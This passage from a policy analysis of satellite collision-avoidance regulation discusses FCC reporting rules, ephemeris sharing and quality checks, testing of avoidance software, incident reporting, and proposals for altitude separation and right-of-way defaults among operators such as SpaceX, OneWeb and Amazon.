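Technical standards are also voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the format of the conjunction data message as ISO 19389. Automated systems can therefore read a warning from any service that uses the format, but the standard does not set a manoeuvre threshold. ISO/TR 16158 gives guidance on how operators can assess and avoid collisions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

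### Should every operator publish the same reports?

SpaceX says publishing figures for only a few companies could mislead the public about how risky those companies' satellites are. It has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that nobody can tell whether 22 outages in six months is a good result without figures from comparable fleets.

The FCC's new half-yearly reports meet part of SpaceX's demand. As described, they include conjunctions but not collision-avoidance outages, which the FCC only encourages operators to report to a tracking service. If the final form matches this description, SpaceX will still have to disclose more than many of its competitors.

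Conjunction counts are of little use for comparing operators that count them differently. An operator that counts every pass within five kilometres will report about 25 times as many conjunctions as one that counts only those within one kilometre, even if their satellites face the same traffic. A useful report would state the counting rule, the manoeuvre threshold, and the collision probability that the operator aims for after a manoeuvre.

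Capella Space, which operates radar satellites, and the Commercial Smallsat Spectrum Management Association, a trade group, argued that the reports would repeat information already in the ephemerides. The FCC replied that an ephemeris may not show which manoeuvres were made to avoid a collision. This is a good answer because a small burn to avoid debris can look just like one that holds a satellite in position.

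The reporting burden should be modest for small fleets. SpaceX's July 2026 report runs to 23 pages, but most of them list individual satellites that it removed from service or that re-entered. The FCC has allowed the Space Bureau to reduce the burden and to consider each constellation's size. Fully exempting small operators would be harder to justify because, as SpaceX points out, even a small system can create a high risk if its operator runs it badly.

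### Should operators have to share ephemerides, and who should check them?

Better ephemerides could have prevented at most seven of SpaceX's 22 latest outages: the five that followed recent launches and the two that involved a Russian and a European satellite. Most of the others involved objects that cannot manoeuvre, and preventing those would require better tracking.

The FCC's rule would have applied to few of the seven. Three of the new satellites came from a Chinese launch, and the Russian and European satellites did not need an American licence unless they served the American market. For newly launched satellites, the most useful steps are early registration and a prompt first ephemeris. The FCC encourages these steps but does not require them. Requiring them would be a practical improvement, with exceptions for satellites that fail or cannot determine their own position so soon.

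Sharing files is easy if a satellite carries a navigation receiver and software can send them automatically. It is harder for a university team whose small satellite has no receiver, because the team may know the satellite's orbit no better than the US military does. For security reasons, military operators may refuse to publish their plans.

Requiring operators to share data does not ensure that the data is accurate. SpaceX wants the FCC or another agency to evaluate the quality of operators' ephemerides. SpaceX also urges operators to stop manoeuvring if they cannot guarantee safety, though that could be dangerous if a satellite needs to avoid a collision.

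A tracking service could do the evaluation by comparing each predicted position with a later measurement. In NASA's test of covariances, a file that states its uncertainty realistically scores about 3 on average. If the file states an uncertainty of 40 metres in each direction but the real errors are typically 500 metres, the average is about 470. Even rough tracking would soon reveal a fault this large, which resembles the understated uncertainty that SpaceX says OneWeb acknowledged in 2021. Detecting smaller faults would require measurements more accurate than the predictions.

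NASA asked the FCC to collect information on ephemeris quality in the half-yearly reports. It also wanted details of high-risk events, debris releases and the disposal of old satellites, all in a standard format. NASA acknowledged that this would add a lot of work and suggested the FCC could exempt some operators. The FCC declined for now because of the burden on the industry, but asked for further comments.

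Whoever checks operators' files would need to be independent. SpaceX has its own tracking system and could probably check many other operators' files, but it competes with some of those operators. A public service such as TraCSS would be a better choice if it could get enough independent tracking data.

### Should a regulator test the software?

A certification scheme would require an operator to show that its avoidance software works before using it. The published failures give little support for such a scheme, because SpaceX attributes none of its reported outages to the decision rule. A test limited to the avoidance software would also have missed the paging fault in the Aeolus case. Still, a bug could affect thousands of satellites at once, and a regulator might prefer to require certification before that happens.

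The main drawback of requiring FCC approval for software updates would be delay. Under the FCC's new licensing process, staff have up to 30 days to check whether an application is complete, and the public usually has another 15 to comment. If the FCC has not acted 60 days after that, it has to tell the applicant why. A software update could therefore wait 105 days before the FCC had to explain the delay. If the update fixed a dangerous fault, the satellites would have to fly with the fault or without automatic avoidance in the meantime.

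Testing the software's behaviour would be quicker than approving every version. A regulator could give operators a set of simulated encounters, including late warnings, false ephemerides, a solar storm and another satellite that moves at the same time. Operators would run each major update on them and submit the results, without having to disclose their code. The regulator would need to keep some cases secret and change them regularly, or operators could adjust their software to pass the test without making it safer in other situations.

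Such testing would be most useful for learned systems, because engineers cannot work out their behaviour by reading a rule. It would also show whether a fixed rule handles bad data sensibly. But it would require expertise that a radio regulator may not have, and it conflicts with the FCC's current policy of relying more on applicants' own certifications. The new rules allow other federal agencies to handle part of a licence review, so the FCC could leave the testing to an agency with more spacecraft experience.

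### Should operators report incidents as they happen?

Half-yearly reports come too late to protect other satellites. SpaceX lost control of Starlink-34343 on 29 March 2026, but its report to the FCC is dated 1 July. Other operators need to know within hours that a satellite can no longer avoid theirs. The FCC encourages operators to tell a tracking service about such failures, and making this compulsory would add little work, because operators would only have to send a short message.

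Investigating a close approach is more expensive, but an investigator with access to operators' records could settle disputes that the public record leaves open, such as those over Astroscale's 2025 manoeuvre and the July 2021 approach to China's space station.

Operators are likely to resist publishing such records, which could reveal commercial details or support a claim against them. An investigator could keep the raw data confidential and publish only the findings. The FCC could require its licensees to cooperate, but it would need China's help to reconstruct both sides of the encounter with the station.

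### Should there be rules on who moves?

Amazon's satellite internet business, then called Kuiper and now Amazon Leo, asked the FCC to require large constellations to stay at different altitudes. The FCC declined to do so "at this time", according to New Space Economy.

Separating large constellations by altitude would reduce encounters between fleets, but it would use up a lot of space. If each constellation had a band 50 kilometres deep, only six would fit between 300 and 600 kilometres. SpaceX's January 2026 licence alone covers orbits from 340 to 365 kilometres and from 475 to 485. A strict separation rule could therefore favour the companies that arrived first.

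It also would not have prevented the best-known disputes. OneWeb's satellite was climbing to its working orbit in 2021, and the two Starlink satellites that approached China's station were also changing height. Satellites have to pass through other operators' bands on their way to and from their working orbits.

A right-of-way rule would cover these cases. It could require the satellite that is passing through to give way, but that satellite may have weak thrusters or may already have failed. It could instead require the satellite that can prepare a manoeuvre faster to give way, but this would give the most work to the operators that have invested in quick, automated avoidance. Companies may also resist orders from a central authority, which is why the engineers on NASA's Starling experiment chose a voluntary notice board.

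A default rule would avoid some of this resistance. Operators could keep their private agreements, and the default would apply only if nobody had accepted responsibility by a fixed time before the encounter. For example, the rule could require the satellite that can wait longest before manoeuvring to move, and the other to keep to its published path. This would stop the operator of the quicker satellite from waiting for the other to act. The FCC could impose such a rule on encounters between its licensees, but applying it to an encounter between a Starlink satellite and China's space station would require an agreement between the US and Chinese governments.
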